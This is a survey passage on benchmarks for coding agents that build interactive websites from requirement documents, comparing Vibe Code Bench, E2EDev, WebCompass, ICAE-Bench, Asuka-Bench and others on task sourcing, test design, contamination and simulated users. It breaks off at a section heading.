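# Evaluating coding agents on end-to-end web development: from requirement documents to interactive, tested websites

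## What these evaluations measure and how they came about

Evaluations of end-to-end web development test whether an AI system can turn a written description into a working website. The system is a coding agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a terminal, a file editor and a browser until it submits a project. The evaluator then starts the site, uses it roughly as a visitor would, and records which requirements it meets. A benchmark is a fixed set of these tasks and a fixed way of grading them, so that different agents face the same work.

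People often use the term vibe coding for describing an application in ordinary language and leaving the implementation to an agent. Most of the resulting applications run in a browser. In the sample studied in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), web applications make up 96.17% of the total, and 95.62% of the code repositories hold more than 5,000 lines. A customer who cannot program cannot realistically check that much code by reading it, and can only try the site.

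### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own only produces text. To build anything, it needs a harness, which is software that runs its commands in a terminal, saves its files, and returns the results for the model to read next. The harness also supplies the tools and instructions, and limits the time or number of actions. During a build, the model might create a few files, start a server, read an error message, correct a file, open the page in a browser, and find a missing menu. The build ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit.

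*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a code agent as a model plus a framework, or harness, that manages tools, files and code execution. Each harness has its own loop, its own way of managing the text the model can see at one time, and its own rule for stopping. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates the model and harness together as one system, so a ranking that lists only model names leaves out part of what was tested.

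### What a working website consists of

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app for finding and reserving parking in crowded areas. The part a driver sees, perhaps a list of spaces and a booking form, is the frontend. It runs in the driver's browser and consists of HTML for structure, CSS for appearance and JavaScript for behavior. The backend runs on a server. It receives the booking, checks that nobody else holds the space, and stores the reservation in a database so that it is still there when the driver reloads the page or comes back next week. Developers call a site with all of these parts full-stack.

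Such a site also needs registration, password login and rules on who may see or change what, so that one driver cannot cancel another's booking. Outside services usually handle payment and email. In Vibe Code Bench, 28 of the 100 applications need these services: nine need only email, six need only the payment service Stripe, and thirteen need both. Tran and colleagues included them partly because they create difficulties that a simple site for adding and editing records does not have. For instance, a payment confirmation may arrive some time after the visitor has paid, and the site's records then have to agree with Stripe's.

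The last part is deployment, which means installing the software the site depends on, giving its parts the addresses and credentials they need to reach each other, and starting everything so that a browser can open the site. Code that looks right in an editor can still fail at this point, and then visitors can't open the site.

Automated tests can inspect a web page through the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements a browser builds when it loads the page. Every heading, button and input field is a node in this tree, with its text and attributes such as an identifier. JavaScript changes the tree while the page is open, so a click on "Reserve" might remove the button and add the word "Booked". A test program can search the DOM for the button, click it, and search again for the change.

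Two sites can meet the same requirement with quite different DOM trees. *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assigns fixed test identifiers to the important components, so that one test can find the same component in different implementations. Tran and colleagues avoid checks tied to the DOM and leave the agent free to structure the interface. Fixed identifiers make tests easy to repeat, but they add something to the requirements that no ordinary customer would write.

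A unit test checks one small piece of a program in isolation, for example by calling the function that calculates a parking fee and comparing the result with the correct fee. An end-to-end test goes through the assembled site as a user would, from login to booking to confirmation. This requires browser automation software, such as Playwright, which opens a browser and clicks, types and scrolls without a person. The instructions can come from a scripted test, which is a program written in advance, or from a browser agent, which is a language model that follows test cases written in plain language.

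Lei, Che and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebCompass* that unit tests and DOM checks can confirm that a button triggers the right response but cannot assess layout or visual quality. Screenshot comparisons capture appearance but are poorly suited to checking behavior that emerges only over several actions.

### The gap left by older benchmarks

Early coding benchmarks were small in scope. In HumanEval, from 2021, a model writes a single function from a description and unit tests check it, so there are no files to organize and nothing to deploy. SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real repositories, and the agent has to repair existing code to resolve an issue reported on GitHub. This is much closer to a programmer's job, but other people have already chosen the architecture and built the rest of the system.

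A separate line of work started from images. In Design2Code, a model writes code to reproduce a webpage from a screenshot, and its score depends on visual similarity, so a checkout button can match the original exactly but do nothing when clicked. WebArena uses working websites, but the agent carries out tasks on them instead of building them.

Some earlier benchmarks also evaluated the generation of whole programs. Liu and colleagues argue that the descriptions in two of them, SoftwareDev and SRDD, are too vague to test. For example, a requirement that a dictionary tool "manage words" could mean editing entries or bookmarking them. Liu and colleagues also consider the grading weak, because SoftwareDev relied on human ratings and SRDD on heuristic indicators that did not involve running the program. *Web-Bench* (2025) came closer to real development, with 50 web projects of 20 tasks each,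 where later tasks depend on earlier ones.

*WebGen-Bench*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, combined the missing pieces by having agents build multi-file websites from written instructions and a second agent test them with 647 test cases. In November 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI released Vibe Code Bench. Its internal name was "zero to one" because its makers thought existing evaluations didn't cover building applications from scratch. Tran and colleagues call it the first benchmark for generating a complete working web application from text alone. *WebGen-Bench* already existed, so that claim depends on what counts as complete. Vibe Code Bench does require the agent to handle a database, logins, payments and email where the application needs them, and to deliver a project that the evaluator can start with a standard procedure.

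Later benchmarks mostly respond to limits in this basic design. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from records of real use, and these include both building new applications and adding features to existing ones. In its successor, *ViBench 2.0*, Catasta (2026) argues that existing coding benchmarks evaluate single, fully specified tasks, and that in many of them the best models already solve almost all the tasks. The products in *ViBench 2.0* therefore grow through a long series of feature requests, and grading comes only at the end.

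In *Vision2Web*, He, Hong and colleagues (2026) objected instead that benchmarks with images mostly involved copying static pages, while those covering whole applications used only text. Vision2Web's tasks supply design images and, above the simplest level, text about how the site should work. WebCompass also uses several kinds of input, including video.

Researchers also disagree about how to examine the finished site. In *WebCraftBench*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a site where a broken button on the entry page blocks access to the features behind it. An evaluation that reads the source code may still credit those features because their code exists. Running the site exposes the fault, but when an agent's check fails, it is unclear whether the feature is missing or the agent didn't find it. *RefCraft* (2026) traces the wider change in grading from measures of visual similarity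 toward models and agents that judge the rendered page.

The same progression has taken place outside web development. According to Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *NL2Repo-Pro*, coding agents at first wrote individual functions, later fixed reported problems in existing projects, and now also create whole repositories when given only the requirements. Websites are convenient for studying that last stage because so much of what matters is visible in the browser.

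### From requirements to a score

Most of these evaluations follow the same sequence.

1. The evaluator writes a requirement document, the text that says what the site must do. Companies use a long form of it, the product requirements document or PRD. Test cases go with it. A test case is a sequence of user actions with expected results that checks one feature, and each action or check within it is a step. For a social media site, one test case in Vibe Code Bench is to create an account, publish a post, comment on it and sign out. Some benchmarks call a test case a workflow or a test plan.
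2. The agent receives the requirements and builds the site in an isolated workspace, with the tools and limits of its harness. It normally does not see the test cases.
3. A deployment check establishes whether the submitted site starts and a browser can reach it. In Vibe Code Bench, a site that fails here fails all of its test cases.
4. A grader examines the running site. The grader is whatever decides between pass and fail, and may be a script, a browser agent, a judging model or a person.
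5. A scoring rule combines the results. It may count the share of test cases that pass, or it may count only builds in which every test case passes, which gives the full-pass rate. Catasta uses the strict rule.

A few benchmarks change the order. In Asuka-Bench, the agent starts from a deliberately incomplete request and receives failed tests as feedback for another round of building. WebCraftBench separates interaction from grading. One agent explores the site without access to the acceptance criteria (the properties the site must show), and judging models then apply those criteria to the recorded evidence.

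### The main benchmarks

The table lists the benchmarks that recur most often in this literature.

| Benchmark | Date | Tasks | What the agent receives | What grades the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebGen-Bench* | 2025 | 101 | Written instructions for a new site | Browser agent |
| E2EDev, Liu and colleagues | October 2025 | 46 projects | Detailed requirements with test identifiers | Scripted tests |
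| Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues | November 2025; paper March 2026 | 100 | Short, non-technical specification | Browser agent |
| ViBench, Zhong and colleagues | 2026 | Tasks from 15 applications | User-facing requirements for a new application or an added feature | Automatic evaluator that operates the site in a browser |
| Vision2Web, He and colleagues | March 2026 | 193 | Design images, with text for all but static pages | Browser agent for function, judging model for appearance |
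| WebCompass, Lei and colleagues | April 2026 | 1,526 | Text, images or video; existing code for edits and repairs | Agent with a browser for new sites, judging model for edits and repairs |
| WebCraftBench, Liu and colleagues | September 2026 | 369 | Real user requests | Judging models, using evidence from an exploring agent |
| ViBench 2.0, Catasta | November 2026 | 17 products, 241 feature requests | Successive feature requests | Browser agent |
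| JoyFrontBench, Qiao and colleagues | November 2026 | 100 | Frontend specification | Judging model with browser evidence, then fixed scoring rules |

Task counts are a poor measure of how much work each benchmark requires. Of the 1,526 tasks in WebCompass, 326 involve building a new site and 1,200 involve editing or repairing existing code. In ViBench 2.0, a single product involves about 14 feature requests on average. The number of test cases also varies. E2EDev has 703 for 46 projects, while Vibe Code Bench has 964 for 100 applications, with 10,131 steps in total.

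The evaluations also differ in what they count as a website. Vision2Web has 100 static pages, 66 interactive frontends and only 27 full-stack sites. In JoyFrontBench, the agent builds a frontend and makes up its own sample data, so a good result is not evidence that the agent can set up a working database or payment system.

Some of the benchmarks keep some of their tasks private, which reduces the chance that a model has seen them during training. Vibe Code Bench has 50 public applications and a separate test set of 50, and ViBench 2.0 has eight public products and nine held-out ones.

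## Choosing the tasks and writing testable requirements

To compare coding agents, an evaluator first needs sites for them to build and a fair way to decide whether each one is right. Benchmark makers take roughly these steps:

1. Find ideas for sites.
2. Write a requirement document for each idea.
3. Derive test cases from the document.
4. Have experienced people review the document and the tests together.
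5. Build the site at least once and try the tests on it.
6. Keep some of the tasks private.

In practice, evaluators go back and forth between these steps, because a trial build often exposes a gap in the requirements.

### Where the tasks come from

The easiest way to get tasks is to invent them. According to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), language models generated the first pool of ideas from consulting case studies, freelance jobs and typical startup products. The final set has 24 apps for personal use, such as a habit tracker, 45 that the founder of a small business might build, and 31 internal company tools, such as one for approving purchase requests. Inventing tasks lets the evaluator choose this mix. Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, wanted enough variety to find both the hardest task a model can do and the easiest one it can't. But nobody asked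 for these apps, so reviewers have to judge whether they resemble real work.

ViBench's tasks are based on apps that people had already tried to build on Replit, a platform where customers describe an app and an agent writes it. Vaezipoor, who works for the Replit investor Georgian, explains in *Vibe Check* that the team wrote plain-English requirement documents inspired by anonymized versions of customers' apps, including a barber shop booking system and a playable version of the party game Mafia. Customers' attempts to build these apps are better evidence of demand than a reviewer's opinion, although the documents don't preserve the customers' own wording. Replit runs ViBench about ten times a week to check its own product, and the tasks suit that purpose well. But they all come from one platform, and another company's customers may want different things.

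E2EDev starts from finished software. Liu and colleagues picked 46 popular GitHub projects that ran, were complete and were quick to evaluate. One language model agent analyzes the code and a second proposes requirements, which people then compare with the behavior of the running original. If a requirement is unclear, they can check the working site. But the need for quick evaluation favors small projects such as calculators and mini games. Existing code also contains many accidental choices, and requirements derived from it can make those choices mandatory. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), which covers PRDs rebuilt from company records, prints a procedure that guards against this. Under that procedure, a name does not become mandatory just because generated code introduced it, and task titles may not create new requirements.

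For JoyFrontBench, Qiao and colleagues interviewed more than 30 engineers and data analysts at JD.com, a Chinese e-commerce company. Interviews can uncover work that has no public record, and the interviewer can ask what the finished page was for. But the benchmark draws on only one company, its specifications are in Chinese, and it includes only self-contained frontends.

Which of these sources is best depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company choosing an agent for its internal tools learns more from the JD.com requests than from a party game, while a platform for hobbyists may learn more from the game.

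### How two benchmarks wrote and reviewed their specifications

Vibe Code Bench went from idea to finished task in five steps. After the ideas came the specifications. A model expanded each idea into a short text on the app's main functions, who may do what, and any required features. Vals AI kept each text under one page and in non-technical language. In the third step, a model generated between 6 and 23 test cases per specification, covering ordinary use and edge cases. (Vals AI gives a range of 20 to 60 on its website, which doesn't fit a set of 964 tests for 100 apps.)

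In the fourth step, product managers and software engineers took over. They checked that the specifications and tests were clear, executable and representative of real work, and changed them where necessary. Engineers verified each test three times to make sure that it passes when the feature works and fails when the feature is broken or missing. Finally, two senior project managers reviewed everything again, looking for missing information, ambiguity, and tests that depend on one another (Tran et al.).

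Test writers can easily make one test depend on another by accident. If one test registers a user and the next logs in as that user, a registration bug makes both fail, and the results depend on the order in which the tests run. The published tests for Zeeter, an imitation of a well-known social network, avoid this dependence by having every test sign up its own users, named zeeter_0, zeeter_1 and so on.

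JoyFrontBench has four stages, starting with the interviews, and relies more on trial builds. In the second stage, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the requests to remove company names, sensitive business information, and any dependence on databases or internal services. This makes the tasks portable, but it probably also removes some of what made the original requests difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the five models that Qiao and colleagues evaluate. It could conceivably benefit from requests in its own phrasing, though people reviewed and revised them afterward.

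The third stage is that review, by people with at least a year of practical frontend experience. Two of them independently asked the same questions about each task:

- Does every scored requirement follow unambiguously from the specification, for a qualified engineer?
- Are the terms and rules consistent?
- Does each criterion check only one thing?
- Can every check produce evidence that someone can observe?

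A third reviewer settled disagreements.

In the fourth stage, a strong coding model built each site, and people worked through its main use by hand. If they found a gap in the specification, they revised it and had the model rebuild the site. If only the code was wrong, they repaired the code. They repeated this until the reviewers accepted the result, then froze the specification and its criteria.

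This produced 100 specifications with 764 tasks and 2,596 criteria. A task is an objective within a site that can be assessed separately. Each criterion is a single check with a starting condition, the actions to take, and the expected observation. Each specification has between 11 and 52 criteria. Of the tasks, 234 cover rules and mechanisms, such as business rules or simulated physics, and 91 cover visual quality.

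Qiao and colleagues also mark some criteria as mandatory because the user's main goal depends on them. For a financial dashboard in the public set, the mandatory criteria include rejecting an invalid transfer and updating the budget view after a valid one. They make these choices before any agent starts building, so they can't adjust the criteria later to fit the results.

A single trial build can miss a gap in the specification if the model happens to guess what the writer meant, and another agent may guess differently. The same problem affects E2EDev, where all the executable tests passed in validation. That is good evidence that a site can satisfy the tests, but it doesn't establish that the tests accept every other correct site. Two or three independent builds would be a stronger check.

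### The rule that connects the text to the tests

Most of this reviewing is meant to ensure that every tested behavior follows from the text the agent received. The agent can't see the tests, so if it fails on a condition that nobody stated, the evaluator learns nothing about its ability. Krishnan's practical standard is that independent developers should be able to use the specification to build a site that passes 100% of the tests.

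*WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule in both directions. It presents a trained frontend agent of the same name and a benchmark, Webdev-Bench. For the benchmark, one language model drafts requests with a hidden checklist and another reviews them. The reviewing model has to trace each check back to a requirement and confirm that every observable commitment in the requirements has a check.

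Zeeter illustrates why both directions matter. Tran and colleagues print its specification and all ten tests, and despite the rounds of review there are several mismatches:

- Posts may have at most 280 characters. One test enters 281 and checks for a message about the limit, but the specification contains no such message. A text box that simply stops accepting input at 280 characters enforces the limit perfectly well and could fail this step.
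- Members can sort the feed by "Trending", a term the specification leaves undefined. The test gives an older post one like and checks that it ranks above a newer post with none. Sorting by likes passes, but sorting by comments, or by a mixture of likes and age, may not.
- In the same test, the second user gives that like, and the next instruction is to sign out of the first user's account. Nobody is signed in to that account at this point, so the step is impossible as written. A person would notice the slip and carry on, while a browser agent might not.
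- Members may edit and delete only their own posts. In the test for this, a member edits and deletes their own post, but nobody tries to change someone else's. A site where any member can delete anything would pass.

Such faults can work against the agent or in its favor. The missing message may cause a good site to fail a test, while the last gap lets a serious error go undetected.

Vals AI has twice corrected problems of this kind. In version 1.1, released in February 2026, it added detail to the specifications for some tested features and clarified the login instructions. It also specified an email address for each test so that two tests would not register the same one by accident. In version 1.1.1, released on November 23, 2026, it repaired or removed test steps that were impossible or ambiguous. It also began requiring every step of a test to pass, which meant that one bad step could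 fail a working feature. The faulty steps had passed expert review and stayed in use for months, so evaluators can expect to keep finding such steps after release.

Version 1.1 also took more work than version 1.1.1, because it changed the specifications and every model had to build its apps again. Version 1.1.1 left the specifications unchanged, so Vals AI only had to regrade the existing apps. When a test and a specification disagree, dropping the check is therefore less work than adding a sentence to the specification, which keeps the check but invalidates the old builds.

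### How much to write down

A longer specification would prevent many of these mismatches, but it would look less like what a customer writes. Krishnan describes this as a conflict between determinism and realism. Vals could have prescribed the structure of the code so that the same unit tests would work on every app, but it chose realism. Its specifications are longer than the usual prompt in a vibe-coding tool and much shorter than a full PRD. Tran and colleagues included everything needed to pass the tests and nothing more.

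Other benchmarks differ in how precisely they specify requirements. Requirements in E2EDev average 64 words each, partly because its scripted tests need stable identifiers to navigate a site. At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues use a model to turn a full PRD into a deliberately vague request.

Benchmark designers may also be tempted to make tasks harder by leaving things out. Dou and colleagues found that advanced models scored 0.98 on an early set of tasks. They then prompted the drafting model to write more like a product manager, with data in untidy prose and some commitments left implicit, such as making sure "the numbers add up". The hidden checklist would test the exact meaning. Yet in a separate step for increasing difficulty, they forbade checks that depend on unstated conventions and the use of vagueness to punish interpretation.

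It is hard to follow both instructions at once. An implicit commitment seems fair when competent developers would all understand it the same way. For example, everyone expects a total to equal the sum of its items, but opinions will differ much more on what preserving the style of an earlier version requires.

Dou and colleagues use several safer ways to add difficulty. They ask for exact calculated values, combine filters with sorting over at least 20 records, and check what happens when a list becomes empty or a user clicks repeatedly. These requirements can be stated openly and still be difficult. They also limit each task to what a careful human frontend developer should be able to get right in two hours.

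### A worked example: the FlowTide email field

Dou and colleagues include one complete PRD, for the landing page of an invented project-management service called FlowTide. Its fourth requirement is an email subscription field above the footer. If a visitor submits an invalid address, such as abc, the page must show "Please enter a valid email address" in red below the input. If the address is valid, the page must show "Subscription successful. Please check your confirmation email" in the same place.

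Although this is a single requirement, at least six things can go wrong separately:

| | Action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the page and scroll to the footer | An email input and a "Subscribe" button are above it |
| 2 | Submit abc | The stated error message appears |
| 3 | Submit abc | The message is below the input |
| 4 | Submit abc | The message is red |
| 5 | Submit ana@example.com | The stated success message appears |
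| 6 | Submit ana@example.com | It appears where the error message would be |

If one criterion covered rows 2 to 4, a page with the right message in gray would get the same result as a page with no message. That is why the JoyFrontBench reviewers rejected criteria that combined several conditions.

The second row is stricter than it looks because it requires a specific error message. If a developer relies on the browser's built-in check for email fields, the site will reject "abc" but show the browser's own warning instead. Failing this site is fair because the PRD specifies the wording, but would be unfair if the PRD only required the site to reject invalid addresses.

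The PRD leaves several things unspecified, including what counts as a valid email address. Almost everyone would reject "abc", but "ana@example", which has no dot, is less clear, and the browser's built-in check accepts it. *Super Library Agent* (2026) includes a company-wide form policy that requires an email address to contain both "@" and ".". This rule is crude, since "@." satisfies it, but two developers would implement it the same way. The policy also requires forms to reject an empty field, keep the visitor's input after an error, and show no sign of success alongside the error. The FlowTide PRD covers none of these points explicitly, though most developers would probably infer that the success message replaces the error, since both belong in the same place.

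The requirements also don't specify whether the error disappears once the visitor starts correcting the address, or whether the same person can subscribe twice. The task is to build a frontend page, and the requirements don't include a mail service, so a tester who waits for the confirmation email would be testing something the agent was never asked to build.

The test writer can avoid most of these difficulties by testing only inputs on which all sensible rules agree, such as abc and ana@example.com. If an open point matters, for example because visitors would be annoyed to lose what they typed, the evaluator should add a sentence about it to the PRD and then a seventh row to the table.

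### Contamination and held-out tasks

A good task becomes less useful once models have trained on it. This problem, called contamination, occurs when a benchmark's tasks, tests or solutions are in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Hiding the tests during the build doesn't help if the model has already trained on them.

The risk of contamination depends partly on where the tasks came from. E2EDev uses popular public repositories, and models have very likely seen some of the original code. Copying it from memory wouldn't be enough to pass the tests, because Liu and colleagues added their own identifiers, but familiarity could still help. Invented specifications and internal company requests are safer at first, but once published, they can enter training data too.

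The usual protection is to keep some tasks private and use them for the main score. Vibe Code Bench and ViBench 2.0 both keep about half of their tasks private. Vibe Code Bench's leaderboard results come from the private half, which has 473 test cases, compared with 491 in the public half. JoyFrontBench has 30 public problems and 70 in its test set, and the two groups share neither specifications nor the situations behind them. This separation matters because a public task that closely resembles a private one reveals much of it.

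Public tasks remain useful because developers can use them to check whether their agent works with the benchmark, and outsiders can judge the quality of the requirements. The faults in Zeeter are visible only because its specification and tests are public. Qiao and colleagues also used their public problems to choose the passing threshold and the reporting rules, which they fixed before running the test set. Otherwise they could have picked, even unintentionally, the threshold and rules that gave the most striking results.

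Holding out some of a benchmark's tasks leaves fewer in each part, which makes it harder to compare results between kinds of site. Of the 50 private apps in Vibe Code Bench, only two need Stripe alone and four need email alone, and Tran and colleagues caution against reading much into the Stripe result. ViBench 2.0 has only nine held-out products, which makes such comparisons even harder.

Private tasks can also leak. To test a model through its provider's service, the evaluator has to send the specification to that provider. Tran and colleagues released records of the agents' actions, along with the apps the agents built, so that others could check the work. If the task is private, a reader may also be able to reconstruct much of its specification from such a record.

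It is hard to tell from a rising score how much contamination matters. In the original ViBench study, the best model passed 45.7% of the tasks. Vaezipoor reports that by May 2026 a newer model passed 87.8% on the public leaderboard. ViBench is open source, so exposure could explain part of the gain, and the leaderboard figure covers a different selection of tasks. But scores on the private half of Vibe Code Bench have also risen, from a best result of 61.8% in the paper to 83.5% on December 3, 2026, under a stricter rule for passing. Some of that gain may come from changes in the grader, but leaked tasks are unlikely to account for most of it.

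Familiarity with a style of task is harder to rule out. Dou and colleagues built both their training tasks and Webdev-Bench from similar material, such as screenshots of public pages and synthetic product specifications. Training raised their model's score on Webdev-Bench from 64.8 to 72.8, but it also raised its score on Vision2Web's interactive frontend tasks from 41.1 to 62.4, so the improvement isn't limited to their own benchmark.

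A benchmark can also replace or extend its tasks. The ViBench team plans to add more complex tasks as models improve. Such changes keep a public benchmark useful for longer, but scores from different months can then be compared only on the tasks they share.

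## Testing agents on vague or changing requests

Few customers write a complete requirement document. Someone might ask for a booking site for a barber shop and mention only after seeing it that clients shouldn't be able to cancel on the day of the appointment. If the agent's site allows same-day cancellations, the agent either never learned the rule or knew it and implemented it incorrectly. A single score can't distinguish these two failures.

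An evaluator can separate them by keeping the hidden requirements and tests the same and varying only the information the agent gets.

| What the agent gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| The complete document | Build the site |
| A vague request, plus every missing detail as a loose list of answers | Organize the details and build |
| A vague request and a user who answers questions | Notice what is missing, ask, organize the answers and build |
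| A vague request only | Guess and build |

An agent that does well in the first row and badly in the last mainly lacks information. If it already does badly in the first row, better questions won't help much. *Ambig-SWE*, a benchmark of underspecified programming tasks, divides the third row into detecting that something is missing, asking a targeted question, and using the answer.

### Questions to a simulated user

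*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to software projects in general. Its 480 tasks come from open-source repositories, with 40 in each of 12 programming languages. The tests compare a program's text output with the expected output and don't use a browser, so the scores don't measure website building. The same design would work for websites.

For each project, a model writes a complete document, called GroundPRD, from the behavior of the working program. It averages 6,764 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Peng and colleagues then produce three vaguer versions:

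- L1 is a short request in the style of a product manager, and leaves out interface details, edge cases and architectural constraints. These requests average 276 tokens and have slightly more than 20 unclear points each.
- L2 restores some of those points.
- L3 keeps most of the complete document. It hides at most three details that are especially hard to guess, such as an arbitrary constant, and makes one or two others vague.

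In another condition, RecoveredPRD, the agent receives the L1 request and all the answers it could have obtained by asking questions. It has the information from the start, but in fragments.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer, in this case DeepSeek-V3.2 in the role of a strict technical lead. The agent may ask up to 16 questions, and each reply covers up to three points. The simulated user works from prepared records, each containing a hidden detail, phrases that should trigger it, and the answer. If a question matches no record, the agent gets a fixed fallback reply.

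The default setting is L1 with questions allowed. These are the results on all 480 projects, with Claude Code as the harness:

| Model | Test cases passed | Hidden details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.0% | 56.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.6% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.8% | 57.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.8% | 44.3% |

The best overall result was 38.2% of test cases passed, but each model passed every test case on only 1 to 13 of the 480 projects. The agents also learned many more details than they implemented. GPT-5.5 recovered more hidden details than Claude Opus 4.8 but passed slightly fewer tests.

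Peng and colleagues compared the levels of vagueness on 50 smaller projects, where the L1 scores were mostly higher (53.3% for GPT-5.5 and 48.2% for Claude Opus 4.8). The four models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5 did best with the complete document. They did worse with RecoveredPRD, even though it contained every recoverable answer, so part of their difficulty must lie in turning scattered answers into a coherent plan. Not every model's scores rise steadily from L1 to L3.

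This conclusion holds only if the fragments together have the same content as the full document. GPT-5.5 compared them and judged the L1 and L3 versions equivalent to the original for all 50 projects. This is reasonable support, but a model could miss a small omission that affects a test.

Two experiments with GLM-5.1 also suggest that a lack of information isn't the main limit. In the first, the agent had example test cases as ready-to-run files in its workspace instead of having to ask for them. Its score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although it recovered a slightly smaller share of the hidden details. Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to immediate feedback, because the agent could run the examples and fix what failed. In the second, the agent scored 22.9% with 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. The drop could be chance on 50 projects, but the additional questions beyond 16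 clearly brought no improvement, even though the agent kept recovering more details.

### Feedback on a first attempt

A customer who can't answer technical questions may still be able to see what is wrong with a page. Wang and colleagues therefore use feedback instead of questions in Asuka-Bench, where the agent starts from a vague version of a complete PRD. The main text of the request has at most 200 words. After the first build, a browser agent runs the hidden test cases, and a model playing the user turns the failures into written feedback, for instance that the price did not change after the visitor selected another product option. The agent then revises the site, with three rounds in total.

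The 50 tasks are self-contained frontends with simulated data, and their 784 test cases check 2,402 expected results. The browser agent skips any test case that depends on one that has largely failed, so the feedback concentrates on likely root causes. With this feedback, GLM-5 repaired 61.8% of the reported failures in the second round, compared with 45.9% when the browser agent ran every test case. Some of this difference may be because the two lists of reported failures were not the same.

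Wang and colleagues also gave six models the complete PRD for a single round. The table shows the share of test cases, weighted by difficulty, that four of these models passed in Claude Code.

| Model | Complete PRD, one round | Vague request, round 1 | Vague request, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.1% | 55.7% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1% | 49.7% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 54.8% | 41.3% | 70.1% |
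| GLM-5 | 50.1% | 40.8% | 76.6% |

In the first round, the six models score between 9 and 18 percentage points lower when the request is vague. Even with the complete PRD, the two best models fail almost a third of the weighted test cases, so building the website is a larger problem for them than missing information.

By the third round, all six models do better than they did with the complete PRD, but by then each agent has also had three attempts, and somebody has tested its work twice. The comparison therefore doesn't show that feedback can replace a good document. To separate these effects, an evaluator would have to give the same agent both the complete PRD and three rounds of feedback, which wasn't done here.

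A single attempt would have missed how much Kimi K2.6's score rose over the rounds. In another harness, OpenHands, it passed only 44.3% of the weighted test cases in the first round but 86.6% in the third, second only to GPT-5.4. Even GPT-5.4, which passed 90.1% of the weighted test cases in OpenHands, passed every test case on only 52% of its sites. In every configuration, agents did worst on edge cases and invalid input, which a short request is particularly likely to omit.

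In Asuka-Bench, the agent learns more about the requirements over time, but the requirements never change. A real customer may see the first version and want something else. *VibeSWEBench*, by Islam, Ali and colleagues, covers part of this by testing how agents respond to developer feedback and develop features over a project's life. Adding features to a finished site can also break the old ones, so separate tests are needed to check that the old features still work.

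### Unclear and contradictory customers

A request can also be hard to use because it is long-winded or contradicts itself. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractWeb-Bench*, take the 101 tasks of *WebGen-Bench* and rewrite each one for four kinds of customer, which gives 404 tasks. One original instruction describes a recycling game for children, with a leaderboard, rewards, a cartoon style, seashell backgrounds for the containers and crimson components. The customers ask for it like this:

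- The minimalist writes only "Make a recycling game website."
- The rambler mentions most of the requirements, in between remarks about the weather, a neighbor's lawn and a new café.
- The intuitive customer replaces precise terms with images, so the containers should recall sandy shores and the other colors a sunset.
- The conflicting customer wants a text-only game with invisible containers, but also wants those containers to have seashell backgrounds.

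At each turn, the agent can clarify by asking one question, implement, verify by inspecting the page in a browser, or submit. It has 15 to 25 turns, depending on the task's difficulty.

The best of the nine models, Qwen3.6-Plus, met 38.8% of the requirements, weighted by complexity. It scored 53.7% with the rambler, 38.6% with the conflicting customer, 36.3% with the intuitive one and 26.5% with the minimalist. All nine models did best with the rambler and worst with the minimalist, so irrelevant text lowered scores much less than missing text.

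The agents rarely asked for missing information. Qwen3.6-Plus asked about one question per hundred sites. GPT-4.1-mini asked the most, at 0.94 per site, but met only 29.4% of the requirements. For every model, fewer than 40% of questions uncovered a hidden requirement.

In ICAE-Bench, by contrast, agents used between 71% and 95% of the questions they were allowed. The two benchmarks differ in both the models tested and the instructions given. Peng and colleagues tell the agent that the document is deliberately incomplete and that it should ask before coding. In InteractWeb-Bench, the agent has to decide whether the request is too vague, and each question uses up a turn. To test whether an agent notices gaps, an evaluator should therefore not tell it that they exist.

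Wang and colleagues tested only two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the original, clear instructions. On average, these two met more requirements and added fewer unrequested elements with the original instructions than with the rewritten versions. Qwen3.6-Plus has no results on the original instructions, so its low score could come largely from trouble building websites.

### How much a simulated user should reveal

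A simulated user with the complete document could answer "What exactly do you want?" by repeating all of it. To prevent this, InteractWeb-Bench requires the model playing the customer to reveal only the part of the instruction that answers the question. For example, its answer to a question about data should not mention colors. This protection depends on the model following the rule, because its prompt contains the whole instruction.

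ICAE-Bench gives its simulated user only the prepared records, not the original code or the hidden tests, which limits what it can reveal by mistake. The agent works in an isolated container, and the evaluator adds the tests only after the build, in a fresh container.

Tight control can also make a simulated user reveal too little. Depending on the model, 20% to 29% of the questions in ICAE-Bench matched no record. Some were probably too broad, but the simulated user's instructions also require the fallback reply to reasonable questions that the records don't cover. A real customer would usually have an answer or would tell the developer to decide.

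The choice of model for the simulated user also affects the score. When Peng and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-5.1 recovered 75.2% of the hidden details instead of 63.8%, but its score fell from 37.4% to 27.4%. The coding agent and the projects were the same. Scores with different simulated users are therefore not comparable, and a report should name the model that simulated the user.

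The feedback in Asuka-Bench gives agents a lot of information because it comes from the same test cases that determine the score. Few customers would check a site so systematically, so the third-round score is best understood as a measure of how well an agent repairs faults that a thorough tester has reported.

### Hidden requirements that nobody could guess

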